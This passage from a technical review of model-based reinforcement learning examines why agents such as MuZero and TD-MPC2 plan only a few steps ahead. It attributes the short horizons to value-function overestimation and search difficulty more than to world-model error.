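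Changing the search method had the largest effect. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before moving to the next, without guidance from the policy network. Using any amount of it made performance much worse, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. An agent that did this performed far worse than one that followed its policy network.

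Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to the value function. MuZero learns values from the states its policy visits, so its estimates are likely to be poor after actions the policy almost never takes. Breadth-first search evaluates all of those actions and can select one whose value is far too high, while MuZero's usual search rarely tries them. The researchers expect the same problem in any planner that relies on a value function without a policy to guide the search, at least in tasks with sparse rewards.

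This explanation fits the result with the true simulator, which rules out errors in predicting the next state. But the breadth-first search also keeps the highest value found below each action, whereas MuZero averages the values. Taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high (the overestimation bias covered in a later section). The experiment does not separate the effect of the missing policy from that of the maximum, and either could account for part of the collapse.

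### What the learned model can support

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined the model more directly, on Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. It compared the total reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. The error grew with the length of the sequence, even for MuZero's own behaviour and within the five or ten steps over which the model was trained. The error was also larger for sequences that were less likely under MuZero's policy.

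Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent developed later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Searching deeper will therefore not reveal that an unfamiliar plan is good if the model predicts low reward for it.

To test planning with the model alone, the team then replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. They compared a search guided by the policy network with one that gave every action the same probability. Without guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true simulator did. In Breakout it did not beat the policy network. He and colleagues conclude that the policy network speeds up the search and also keeps it where the model is accurate.

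The 128-step planning horizon in Lunar Lander severely tests a model trained to predict ten steps ahead, since MuZero normally stops at a new state and uses its value network to estimate the remaining return. With the value network in place, the agent's search did substantially better than its policy network throughout training on all three tasks. Hamrick and colleagues found that search helped most fully trained agents only slightly, possibly because their policies had less left to learn.

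Guei and colleagues asked how MuZero can play so well with a model whose predictions drift from the real game. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a network that turns hidden states back into images. In these images, the board positions stayed recognisable for several steps and were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred sooner.

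In Go, the value estimates degraded less than the images. Individual estimates became less accurate along the rollout, but some were too high and others too low, so the average over 15 or 30 consecutive states was much more accurate. MuZero's search relies on such averages. In Pong, averaging did not help because the estimates were consistently off in one direction, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. The search therefore still works with a drifting model if the errors cancel out or stay small.

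Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations for the trained agents. Performance improved with more simulations in Go and Gomoku, and stayed the same in Pong because the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the value estimates.

The drop in Ms. Pacman may not occur in stronger agents. The agents in this study used small networks and trained with 16 or 18 simulations per move. Their Ms. Pacman agent scored about 4,500 points, while the original MuZero scored about 243,000 after far more training. Across all 57 Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that performance declined only slightly with very long searches.

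### Deeper trees in OptionZero

Huang and colleagues found a case in which deeper search went along with better play. Their agent, OptionZero, adds a network that proposes a sequence of actions, called an option. The dynamics network can predict the result of the whole sequence at once, so each simulation can reach further. The agent can also carry out the whole sequence in the game without searching again between actions.

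"OptionZero: Planning with Learned Options" compares a plain MuZero with two versions of OptionZero, one with options of up to three actions and one with options of up to six. All three were trained on 26 Atari games with 50 simulations per search. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

| Longest option | Average tree depth | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
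| 1 (plain MuZero) | 14.5 | 923% | 328% |
| 3 | 20.7 | 1,054% | 392% |
| 6 | 24.9 | 1,026% | 330% |

The version with three-action options beat plain MuZero on 20 of the 26 games, though about two-thirds of its gain in mean score came from two games, James Bond and Up 'n Down. The version with six-action options searched deepest, but its median score was almost the same as plain MuZero's.

Options also change the agent's actions and the data it learns from, not only the length of its lookahead. In Hero, the average search depth fell from 22.3 steps to 12.2 as options got longer, yet the score rose from about 13,600 to 19,900. Huang and colleagues point out that the deepest trees in Hero became much deeper, so the agent may have searched deeply only in the few states that needed it.

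### Do these tasks test long reasoning?

The tasks behind the two-step result may be too easy to need deeper search. Hamrick and colleagues themselves suggest that popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, may not fully measure an agent's ability to reason. They note that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time.

Sokoban is the hardest case to interpret. A single bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves before the end, which seems to require lookahead, yet the policy network alone solved 85% of the puzzles. Sokoban may need less lookahead than it seems to, or training with search may have taught the network to recognise bad pushes without simulating their consequences. In the second case, the task does need reasoning, but the agent does most of it during training.

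That saving would last only while new situations resemble old ones. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then moving them to new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that performance dropped sharply. The true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze. With thousands of simulations, scores began to fall even with the simulator, which again suggests that the value and policy networks had learned too little about the new mazes for search to make up the difference.

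The clearest evidence that more search helps on hard tasks comes from Go. Hamrick and colleagues found that deeper trees produced better policies and that the agent needed search at test time, even on the small board against an amateur-level opponent. On the full 19×19 board, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move. But extra time makes a search wider as well as deeper, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from depth.

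The Atari average also hides poor results on a few games with very distant rewards. The original MuZero scored 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where human testers averaged 4,753 and 6,464 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning anything. A search of about 15 steps doesn't reach that first reward, and a value network trained on games without any rewards can't predict it. Searching somewhat deeper would probably not help, because the agent first has to find the reward by exploring.

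## Why do TD-MPC agents plan only a few steps ahead?

MuZero's tree search needs a list of possible actions to branch on, but a robot's motors can each take any setting within a range. Even five settings for each of Walker's six motors would give 15,625 possible actions at every step. TD-MPC, an agent designed for this kind of continuous control, has a latent model, a policy network and a value function, as MuZero does, but it searches by sampling whole sequences of actions. It plans five steps ahead, and its successor, TD-MPC2, plans three.

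Short plans can work because the value function at the end of each plan accounts for most of the future reward. Longer plans take more time to compute, and they have seldom helped trained agents much. The evidence on how much they help is thin, because few studies have varied the horizon and some of those changed other things too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

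### A model that never reconstructs observations

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced TD-MPC. "Temporal difference learning" is the technical name for learning values by bootstrapping. Both versions of the agent consist of five neural networks:

- The encoder turns an observation into a latent state.
- The dynamics network predicts the next latent state from a latent state and an action.
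- The reward network predicts the reward for that action.
- The value network, Q, estimates the return from taking an action in a latent state.
- The policy network proposes an action.

Unlike PlaNet and Dreamer, TD-MPC doesn't learn to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting everything in an image makes errors compound and wastes effort on details, such as shading, that don't affect the task.

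To train the networks, the agent takes a short recorded sequence, encodes only its first observation and rolls the model forward through the recorded actions. At each step, it trains the predicted reward to match the real one, and the predicted value to match the real reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It also trains the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation, which the original MuZero does not do. On 15 DMControl tasks, TD-MPC gave more consistent results with this latent-state training than without it or with observation reconstruction instead.

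Each step of the sequence counts half as much in training as the one before, so the model learns mainly to be accurate over the first few steps, which are the ones the planner uses.

The value network's training target uses the policy network's choice of next action, because running the planner for every target would take an enormous amount of computation. The score of an H-step plan therefore estimates the return from taking H optimised actions and then following the policy. A longer horizon helps only if the extra optimised actions are better than those the policy would have chosen, so deeper planning helps less as the policy improves.

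### How the planner picks an action

TD-MPC plans with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which refines sampled plans over several rounds much as the cross-entropy method does. TD-MPC2's version has these distinctive features:

- The bell curves start centred on the previous decision's plan, moved forward by one step.
- The policy network proposes 24 of the 512 candidate plans, and the rest come from the curves.
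- The planner keeps the 64 best plans and gives each one a weight proportional to e^(0.5 × score). The weighted average of these plans becomes the new centre of the curves, and their weighted spread becomes the new width.
- Robots with 20 or more motors get eight rounds of search instead of six.

The policy's proposals give the search a good starting point without restricting it, because the planner drops any that score badly. The policy also supplies the action that Q uses to evaluate the end of each plan, as *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) describes. That paper calls combining planning with temporal difference learning an effective way to reduce the planning horizon.

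### A planning step with numbers

Suppose Walker compares two three-step plans with γ = 0.99. One is a lunge that gains speed but leaves the body tilted. The other is a steady stride. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Lunge | Steady stride |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Discounted sum of rewards | 2.82 | 2.38 |
| Value of the final state | 74 | 80 |
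| The same value, discounted by 0.99³ | 71.80 | 77.62 |
| Score | 74.62 | 80.00 |

The lunge scores higher on the three rewards alone. Adding the terminal value puts the steady stride 5.4 points ahead, even though the planner simulates no fall in either case, because the value network has learned that a tilted body tends to earn less later.

MPPI then combines the plans. If it kept only the lunge and the stride, the stride would get about 15 times the weight of the lunge. Suppose the lunge starts with a hip torque of 0.9 and the stride with 0.3. MPPI would move the centre for the first hip torque to 0.34, whereas the cross-entropy method, which weights all the plans it keeps equally, would move it to 0.6.

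The agent's choice in this example also depends heavily on the value network. The lunge earns only 0.44 more reward, so a difference of 0.46 between the two final values is enough to outweigh it. That difference is less than 1% of either value. If the value network overestimated the tilted state by six points, the agent would lunge.

TD-MPC2 partly protects against value errors by training five value networks and computing each target from the lower estimate of two chosen at random. In the TD-MPC2 paper, Hansen and colleagues also tried penalising plans on which the networks disagreed, using an agent trained on recorded data from 80 tasks. A small penalty raised its average score from 56.5 to 62.0, but a penalty ten times as large lowered it to 44.1. The planner was evidently choosing some plans because of value errors, at least in an agent that could not correct them with new experience.

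### The horizon and discount settings

Because of action repeat, a horizon of three or five decisions covers different amounts of simulated time on different tasks. Meta-World tasks use a simulated robot arm, and MyoSuite tasks use a simulated human hand driven by muscles.

| Agent and tasks | Simulator steps per action | Planning horizon, in decisions (simulator steps) | γ | Objective horizon, in decisions (simulator steps) |
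|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC, Walker | 2 | 5 (10) | 0.99 | 100 (200) |
| TD-MPC, Quadruped | 4 | 5 (20) | 0.99 | 100 (400) |
| TD-MPC, Cartpole | 8 | 5 (40) | 0.99 | 100 (800) |
| TD-MPC2, DMControl | 2 | 3 (6) | 0.99 | 100 (200) |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 2 | 3 (6) | 0.95 | 20 (40) |
| TD-MPC2, MyoSuite | 1 | 3 (3) | 0.95 | 20 (20) |

γ differs because TD-MPC2 ties the objective horizon to episode length. On Meta-World and MyoSuite, an episode lasts 100 decisions, so γ is 0.95. If reward is constant, the terminal value makes up 86% of a three-step plan's score on these benchmarks, compared with 97% on DMControl.

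TD-MPC2 used a three-step horizon on all 104 tasks in its paper and beat the earlier agents in each of the four groups of tasks. This is good evidence that three steps are enough for a strong agent, but the paper doesn't compare horizons, so it doesn't show whether three is the best number. Its list of changes from TD-MPC also doesn't include the cut from five steps to three.

### What happens when a trained agent plans less

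The TD-MPC paper varies the horizon only at test time. Hansen and colleagues took agents trained with a five-step horizon and six rounds of search, then changed one of the two settings. They did this on five DMControl tasks, with five training runs per task.

On Quadruped Walk, where the agent controls a four-legged robot with 12 motors, more planning generally gave better results, but halving the number of planning rounds did not make them worse. On Quadruped Run, cutting the horizon from five steps to one did not significantly reduce performance. On tasks with simple dynamics, such as Cartpole, the amount of planning made relatively little difference.

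Acting directly from the policy network generally worked worse than planning, and the gap tended to be larger on tasks with many motors, including both Quadruped tasks. Planning helped on Quadruped Run, even though planning more than one step ahead did not help further. Most of the benefit there probably came from the search for the next action, since a one-step planner compares hundreds of actions in the current state, while the policy network has to produce a good one in a single pass. Outside Go, MuZero's results followed a similar pattern, with the number of simulations mattering more than their depth.

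The test doesn't show how far ahead TD-MPC should plan during training, because the agents had already learned their value functions from data gathered with a longer horizon. An agent that planned only one step ahead from the start might have gathered worse data.

Hansen and colleagues compared ways of choosing actions in TD-MPC2 on three of the hardest tasks and in an 80-task agent. They report that all their design choices contributed meaningfully to performance. The next section compares TD-MPC2, with and without planning, to MR.Q, which does not plan.

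The TD-MPC paper also tested a planner with the true simulator and a ten-step horizon but no value function. It did well on locomotion but tended to fail when rewards were sparse. A perfect model and twice TD-MPC's horizon did not make up for the missing value function. The comparison is a little unfair because this planner used 200 candidates and four rounds to save computing time, but more candidates would not help if no ten-step plan reached a reward.

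### The cost of longer plans

TD-MPC plans before every action, so each extra step makes it slower to act. With a five-step horizon and six rounds of planning, a decision on Quadruped Run took about 20 milliseconds on one graphics card, which Hansen and colleagues consider fast enough for many robots. A one-step horizon cut the time to about 12 milliseconds, and using the policy network alone was nearly six times as fast as planning.

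Planning time grew roughly linearly with the horizon. The two measurements imply a fixed time of about 10 milliseconds plus 2 milliseconds per step, so a 20-step plan would take about 50 milliseconds, which allows only 20 decisions per second. Faster hardware and code would reduce these times. The TD-MPC2 paper reports roughly doubling the planner's speed through better code.

Planning also slows training, because the agent plans while it collects experience. On a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, TD-MPC needed 12.9 hours for 500,000 simulator steps, compared with 1.8 hours for the model-free agent SAC. Some of the difference comes from training the model over several steps. TD-MPC learned more from each simulator step, so both agents solved the task in a little over nine hours. A longer horizon would have to improve learning enough to make up for the extra computation.

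Longer plans are also harder to search, as the benchmark of planners without value functions showed. The dog in DMControl has 38 motors, so a three-step plan has 114 numbers and a 20-step plan has 760.

TD-MPC starts training with a one-step planning horizon and lengthens it to five steps over the first 25,000 decisions. Hansen and colleagues say that without this schedule, errors in the untrained model would dominate the plans.

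### A longer horizon with a different model

In TD-MPC, the horizon H sets both the length of a plan and the length of the sequences on which the model trains, so lengthening it can make training unstable. Even with H = 5, exploding gradients sometimes caused TD-MPC to diverge. TD-MPC2 prevents this by keeping the values in the latent state within fixed limits.

Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in *Efficient Dynamics Modeling in Interactive Environments with Koopman Theory*. When they trained an ordinary neural-network model on sequences longer than ten steps, its gradients often exploded. They replaced it with a model based on Koopman theory, which describes a complicated system with simple linear equations by moving it into a space with more dimensions. An encoder learns that space, and the model updates each latent number in it separately, multiplying the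 number by a fixed factor and adding a term that depends on the action.

This structure lets the researchers set how quickly gradients grow or shrink. They chose factors slightly below 1 in magnitude, so gradients shrink slowly with distance. Old prediction errors also shrink, because the model's stretch factor is below 1. The model can also compute all the steps of a sequence in parallel. On recorded data from three simulated robots, it predicted states and rewards over 100 steps considerably better than the ordinary network.

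Mondal and colleagues then put the Koopman model into TD-MPC with a horizon of 20 and reported better performance than the standard agent, which uses five. Agents with a terminal value can therefore work with horizons longer than five steps, but the longer horizon may not have caused the improvement, because the model changed at the same time. Separating the two effects would have required running the Koopman model at five steps as well, and the ordinary model at 20 if it could train at that length.

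### Two recent tests of the horizon

The HaM-World test described earlier isolates the effect of plan length because it used a frozen agent. The agent did best with plans of 6 to 14 steps and worse at 20. Planning 20 steps also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as planning the default six. The plan was 3.3 times as long, so planning time rose at least roughly in proportion to plan length.

Since only the planner changes, the drop must come from planning further with that particular agent. But the test favours horizons close to the one used in training. *HaM-World* trains its model on sequences of eight steps, so a 20-step plan relies on predictions well beyond the training length. The agent also learned its values from experience gathered with six-step plans. Its planner starts with only 128 candidates, a quarter of TD-MPC2's number, which may be too few to search longer plans well. An agent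 trained with a 20-step horizon and a larger search could do better at 20 steps than this one did.

The horizons of 6 to 14 steps also cover more simulator time than a direct comparison with TD-MPC2's three steps suggests. HaM-World holds each action for four simulator steps on most tasks, so its default plan covers 24 simulator steps, four times as many as a TD-MPC2 plan on DMControl. The agents had trained for only 100,000 simulator steps, compared with at least 4 million in the TD-MPC2 experiments on the same suite. Their value functions were probably still inaccurate, which makes simulated reward more useful and may lengthen the best horizon.

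Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, took the other approach and trained a separate agent for each horizon. VIGOR extends TD-MPC2 to cope with visual changes not seen in training, such as new backgrounds, lighting or camera positions. Agents trained with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps ended at comparable returns, though those with longer horizons reached them more slowly. The comparable returns may be surprising, because a changed background can distort the first latent state, and the model then passes that error through every step of the plan.

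This design is closer to the choice a developer faces, because the model, values and policy all adapt to the horizon. But the cause of the slower learning is unclear, since a larger H lengthens both the plans and the training sequences. The model may also have learned little about distant steps, even from the longer sequences. If VIGOR keeps TD-MPC2's rule of halving the weight at every step, the tenth step gets 1/512 of the first step's weight. The test stops at ten steps, within the range where HaM-World still planned well on some tasks, so the two results are compatible.

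## Is model error what keeps useful horizons short?

Researchers usually attribute short horizons to errors in the world model. Small errors grow along a rollout, so developers keep rollouts short, and on this view a more accurate model should make longer ones useful. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this the common opinion and note that it has motivated a large research effort to build better models.

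Giving the agent the true simulator removes model error, so it directly tests whether that error keeps useful horizons short. Some results already count against this explanation. The planners in the 2019 benchmark did worse at long horizons even with the true dynamics, and the true simulator added only about two points to MuZero's median score. Palenicek and colleagues ran the test on agents that use rollouts during training, and *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that plan before each action. In both studies, model error mattered less than the usual explanation suggests, and the quality of the value function mattered a great deal.

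### Value expansion with a perfect model

Value expansion means using rollouts to improve the estimates from which a model-free agent learns. The agent here is SAC, the learner inside MBPO. Critic expansion inserts H simulated steps between the real reward and the value estimate in the critic's training target:

target = r + γ·r̂₁ + … + γ^H·r̂_H + γ^(H+1)·V(ŝ_H)

Here r is the recorded reward, r̂₁ to r̂_H are the rewards the current policy earns in the simulated steps, and V(ŝ_H) is the critic's value estimate for the state where the rollout stops. The formula leaves out SAC's additional reward for randomness in its actions. With H = 0, the method is ordinary SAC.

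Actor expansion uses the rollout to train the policy network instead. SAC normally moves the policy towards actions with high critic values. With actor expansion, it moves the policy towards actions that raise the sum of H simulated rewards and the final value estimate. The gradient therefore passes back through every simulated step. The first Dreamer uses both kinds of expansion, but Palenicek and colleagues tested each separately.

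The extended version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), covers five continuous control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging one up on a cart, and making Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah run. The team tried horizons of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, with nine training runs per setting. Each kind of expansion used either the true simulator or a learned model made of five neural networks, similar to MBPO's.

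They also tested RETRACE, a model-free method that uses recorded steps instead of simulated ones. The recorded actions came from older policies, so RETRACE gives less weight to the rest of a sequence after an action the current policy would be unlikely to take.

With the simulator, critic expansion raised final performance by up to about 20% over ordinary SAC. Nearly all of the gain came within five steps, and the confidence intervals for different horizons mostly overlapped. With the learned model, critic expansion brought no clear gain in final performance, so the perfect model's advantage was roughly that 20%. In the 2023 version, a task-by-task comparison of learning curves had shown no clear trend in favour of the better model. The gain became visible when results from the five tasks were pooled.

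Actor expansion did not improve final performance even with the simulator, and long horizons made it so much worse that on most tasks the agent could no longer learn a good policy. RETRACE performed about as well as critic expansion with the learned model, and its results varied less with the horizon.

It was also far cheaper. The table gives the training time for Hopper and Walker2d when the model-based versions use the simulator.

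| Horizon | 0 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic expansion | 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 5 h 30 min | 30 h 20 min |
| Actor expansion | 20 min | 9 h 40 min | 55 h | 278 h |
| RETRACE | 20 min | 20 min | 23 min | 40 min |

The team repeated the test on four games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, again with nine runs each. They used DQN, a model-free method that has no policy network and takes the action with the highest value, so only critic expansion applied. Horizons of up to ten steps brought no benefit even with the true simulator, and the longer ones sometimes lowered the score.

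### Why the gains ran out

Palenicek and colleagues then looked for the cause, starting with the critic's targets. They took 25 snapshots of an agent from one SAC training run, sampled 10,000 recorded state-action pairs for each, and compared the targets at each horizon with the policy's actual returns over 300 steps. With longer rollouts, the spread of the targets matched that of the actual returns better, but the average target was almost the same at every horizon. The critic was already about right on average, so extra simulated steps had little to correct. This resembles the idealised case in which the value function is exact and H does not matter.

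The targets did become much noisier as the horizon grew, because the policy acts partly at random. The team tested whether this noise cancelled out the benefit of longer rollouts by switching to DDPG, whose deterministic policy adds no randomness. The gains still ended early. Averaging each SAC target over 30 rollouts for the critic, or ten for the actor, did not change the pattern either.

Exploding gradients partly explain why actor expansion fails. On HalfCheetah, the policy's gradients exploded at horizons of three steps or more with the simulator, but only at 20 or more with the learned model. A perfect model can therefore be harder to learn from than an approximate one, possibly because a neural network smooths over the abrupt forces when a foot hits the ground. The critic's gradients stayed within a normal range, as expected, because critic expansion does not pass gradients through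 the rollout.

The discount factor did not seem to matter, but the team varied it only on the pole-balancing task, the simplest of the five.

These tasks are fairly easy, and none of the robots has more than six motors. A critic may be much less accurate on a humanoid with dozens of motors, which would leave more error for a perfect model to correct. The team claims only that improving on current models would bring small gains, not that poor models are harmless.

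Palenicek and colleagues excluded agents such as MBPO, which train on simulated steps as if they were real. A perfect model would clearly help such an agent, because it would supply unlimited real experience without further steps in the environment. It is less clear whether a perfect model would make longer rollouts worthwhile, since MBPO did worse on Hopper with long rollouts even when they were accurate.

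### The odds of finding a good plan

A planning agent has to find a good action sequence as well as score it correctly. Chang and colleagues use a simple example to show that the search can fail even if the model and the value function are both perfect. The agent starts at the beginning of a chain of states and has A possible actions. One moves it a step along the chain, and any other sends it permanently to a dead end. The only reward is at the far end of the chain.

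Suppose the agent plans n steps ahead by drawing m action sequences at random. A sequence has a value above zero only if all n actions are the right one, which happens with probability 1/A^n, or A^−n. The chance that a sequence fails is 1 − A^−n, and the chance that all m fail is (1 − A^−n)^m. The chance of finding at least one good plan is therefore

1 − (1 − A^−n)^m

The table gives this chance for ten actions.

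| Plan length n | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random plans | 63% | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000,000 random plans | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.01% |

Each extra step multiplies the number of plans the agent needs by ten, so a search a thousand times as large reaches only three steps further. With the perfect value function, a one-step search would find the right action. Planning further ahead in this example adds no information and makes the right action harder to find.

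The chain is an extreme case because one wrong action ruins the plan. In Walker, the agent can usually recover from a slightly clumsy step, so many plans are nearly as good as the best one. Planners such as TD-MPC2 also draw some candidates from a policy network. If the network picked the right action 90% of the time, 24 candidates would almost certainly include a perfect ten-step plan. At 50%, the chance would be about 2%. How well a long search works therefore depends heavily on how good the policy already is.

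### Planning made a good agent worse

The chain is Chang and colleagues' only case with a perfect model, and their experiments use learned ones. They started from MR.Q, a model-free agent that trains a world model only to learn a useful representation of its observations. MR.Q never simulates anything, but its networks closely resemble TD-MPC2's, so the team could add TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, with the same three-step horizon, and also remove the planner from TD-MPC2.

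The experiments used ten training runs of a million steps per task. Scores on the five Gym tasks are scaled so that random play is 0 and TD3, a standard model-free agent, is 1. Adding the planner cut MR.Q's average on these tasks from 1.46 to 0.67. On Walker2d, MR.Q's return fell from 6,039 to 169. Its average on 28 DMControl tasks also fell, from 0.84 to 0.65 of the maximum score.

An inaccurate model does not explain the drop. The team measured both agents' errors on 17 tasks, after changing one layer of MR.Q so that its latent states had the same form as TD-MPC2's. MR.Q predicted latent states more accurately on 13 of the tasks, and its full plan score, which includes the terminal value, was closer to the true return on 11. Yet planning helped MR.Q on only one task, Ant, and helped TD-MPC2 on 12. The error comparisons are rough, since the two agents' latent states can encode different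 information even when they have the same form. But a model error large enough to ruin MR.Q's planning should have shown up in them.

Planning raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 of the 12 DMControl tasks in the comparison but lowered it on four of the five Gym tasks.

### How planning inflates value estimates

Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimation bias. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 80, and the value network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 88 on average, so an agent that always picks the highest estimate will tend to overestimate the value of the action it picks. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

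A model-free agent partly corrects its own overestimates, because when it overrates an action, it takes that action, earns less than expected and lowers the estimate. This correction is weaker when a planner chooses the actions. The value network's training target still uses the action that the policy network would choose, but the planner often chooses a different one, so the agent's recorded experience may contain nothing about the policy network's action. The value network then has to extrapolate, and no real outcome corrects an estimate that is too high.

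*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small graph that has two end states, one of which the agent overrates. From a starting point on the left, a one-step planner always finds the best route, so the agent never visits the overrated state or learns its true value. When the agent later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed its value estimates greedily would have visited the overrated state at once and corrected the error.

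Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the return its policy network earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with four motors. For a humanoid with 61 motors, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task. The estimates did not converge to the true values as training continued.

Chang and colleagues compared the value estimates with the planner's return instead. The value function often overestimated this return too. It ought to underestimate it, because it is trained on the policy network's choices and the planner usually acts better than the network. Adding planning to MR.Q raised the overestimation on nearly every task, and Ant, the one task where planning helped, had the least. For TD-MPC2, overestimation remained high on the tasks where planning hurt.

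### What value errors imply for the horizon

Overestimation does not by itself favour short plans. Lin and colleagues adapt the bound from *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* to an agent that trains a policy network and a value function while a planner acts. Their expression for the model's contribution is a sum over the rollout. If value estimates can be as large as the largest possible return, the sum simplifies and the bound becomes

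loss ≤ 2γ·R·ε_m/(1−γ)² + ε_p/(1−γ^H) + 2γ^H·(1+γ²)·ε_v/((1−γ^H)·(1−γ)²)

The loss is the gap between the best possible long-run return and the planner's, and R is the largest possible reward for one step. The errors are ε_m for the model, ε_p for the planner's failure to find the best plan, and ε_v for the value function.

The planning horizon H does not appear in the first term, so under this bound a longer plan does not increase the loss from model error, and it reduces the weight on value error. However, ε_p can grow with H because good long plans are harder to find, as in the chain example.

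Like MBPO's guarantee, the bound is very loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a value error of 0.01 alone allows a loss of about 12,900 at H = 3, more than 100 times the largest possible return. The bound is useful here mainly because it shows that, even in a worst-case analysis, the loss from long plans need not come from model error.

### Correcting the value function

Lin and colleagues keep the policy network close to the actions the planner has taken, so that the value network evaluates familiar actions. Their agent, TD-M(PC)², adds one term to TD-MPC2's policy training and needs no extra computation. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid with hands, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score. A version whose policy only imitated the planner did almost as well on the two tasks where they tested it.

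*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) introduces BMPC, which trains its policy network entirely by imitating the planner and its value network to estimate the value of that improved policy. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested BMPC on 42 tasks. On the seven hardest DMControl tasks, it needed 90,000 steps on average to reach a good score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. BMPC's policy network performed nearly as well without planning as with it.

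In an ablation on two of those tasks, using the imitating policy only to suggest plans did not improve performance. Performance improved when the team also trained the value function on that policy.

Chang and colleagues object that the planner's choices change quickly during training, which makes them an unstable target for imitation. Their agent, MRS.Q, adds planning to MR.Q and leaves the policy's training unchanged. It trains ten value networks and uses their lowest estimate, both in the training targets and at the end of each simulated plan. If one network overrates an action by chance, the other nine are unlikely to all overrate it too. MRS.Q still plans three steps ahead.

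The team compared these agents on more than 50 tasks. In the table, Gym scores use the scale described above, and the other scores are fractions of 1,000 points. The HumanoidBench tasks come in two versions, with and without hands, and the hands add many more motors to control.

| Agent | Plans? | Gym | DMControl | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
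| MR.Q with planning | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | Yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q recovered the performance that MR.Q lost when planning was added, and it had the highest average in three of the four groups. Its lead is clear only on the humanoid with hands. On Gym, its confidence interval overlaps that of MR.Q, which does not plan, and on DMControl it scored slightly lower than MR.Q. Planning was also slow, and a million steps on HalfCheetah took 53 hours with MRS.Q, compared with 10 hours with MR.Q.

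The ablations support overestimation as the main cause. With two value networks instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on DMControl. When the planner used the average of the networks and the training targets kept the minimum, the score fell by 0.33 on Gym. So the planner exploits overestimated values as well as causing them during training. Taking the minimum of ten networks also helped TD-MPC2, but much less (0.11 on the humanoid with hands, and 0.07 on Gym, which is within the margin of error).

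Some of MRS.Q's gains may not come from planning. The main comparison has no version of MR.Q with ten value networks and no planner, so the networks alone might explain part of the improvement. The team also gave ten times as much weight to predicting when an episode ends, a change the ablations do not test. This could matter on Gym, where a fall ends the episode in most tasks. Termination prediction may also partly explain the low Gym scores of TD-M(PC)² and BMPC, because Chang and colleagues had to add it to both agents.

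### How much model error still matters

BMPC gives the strongest support here for the usual explanation, that model error keeps useful horizons short. Wang, Guo and colleagues computed its value targets inside the world model and found that one simulated step worked better than several. They suspect compounding error, because BMPC keeps TD-MPC2's short training sequences, and they expect targets with more simulated steps to work once models improve.

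Model error is a reasonable explanation, but the BMPC paper did not test it with a true simulator. Palenicek and colleagues ran that test for a similar use of rollouts, and the gains ended at about five steps. Their tasks were easier than BMPC's, so a perfect model might help BMPC more.

Chang and colleagues did not vary the planning horizon in their ablations, so it is unknown whether longer plans would help MRS.Q once its value estimates are sound.

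## How much is lost when the objective itself is short?

TD-MPC2 needs to plan only three steps ahead because its value function accounts for reward a hundred decisions away. A short objective leaves that reward out, and a more accurate model or more thorough search can't make up for the omission.

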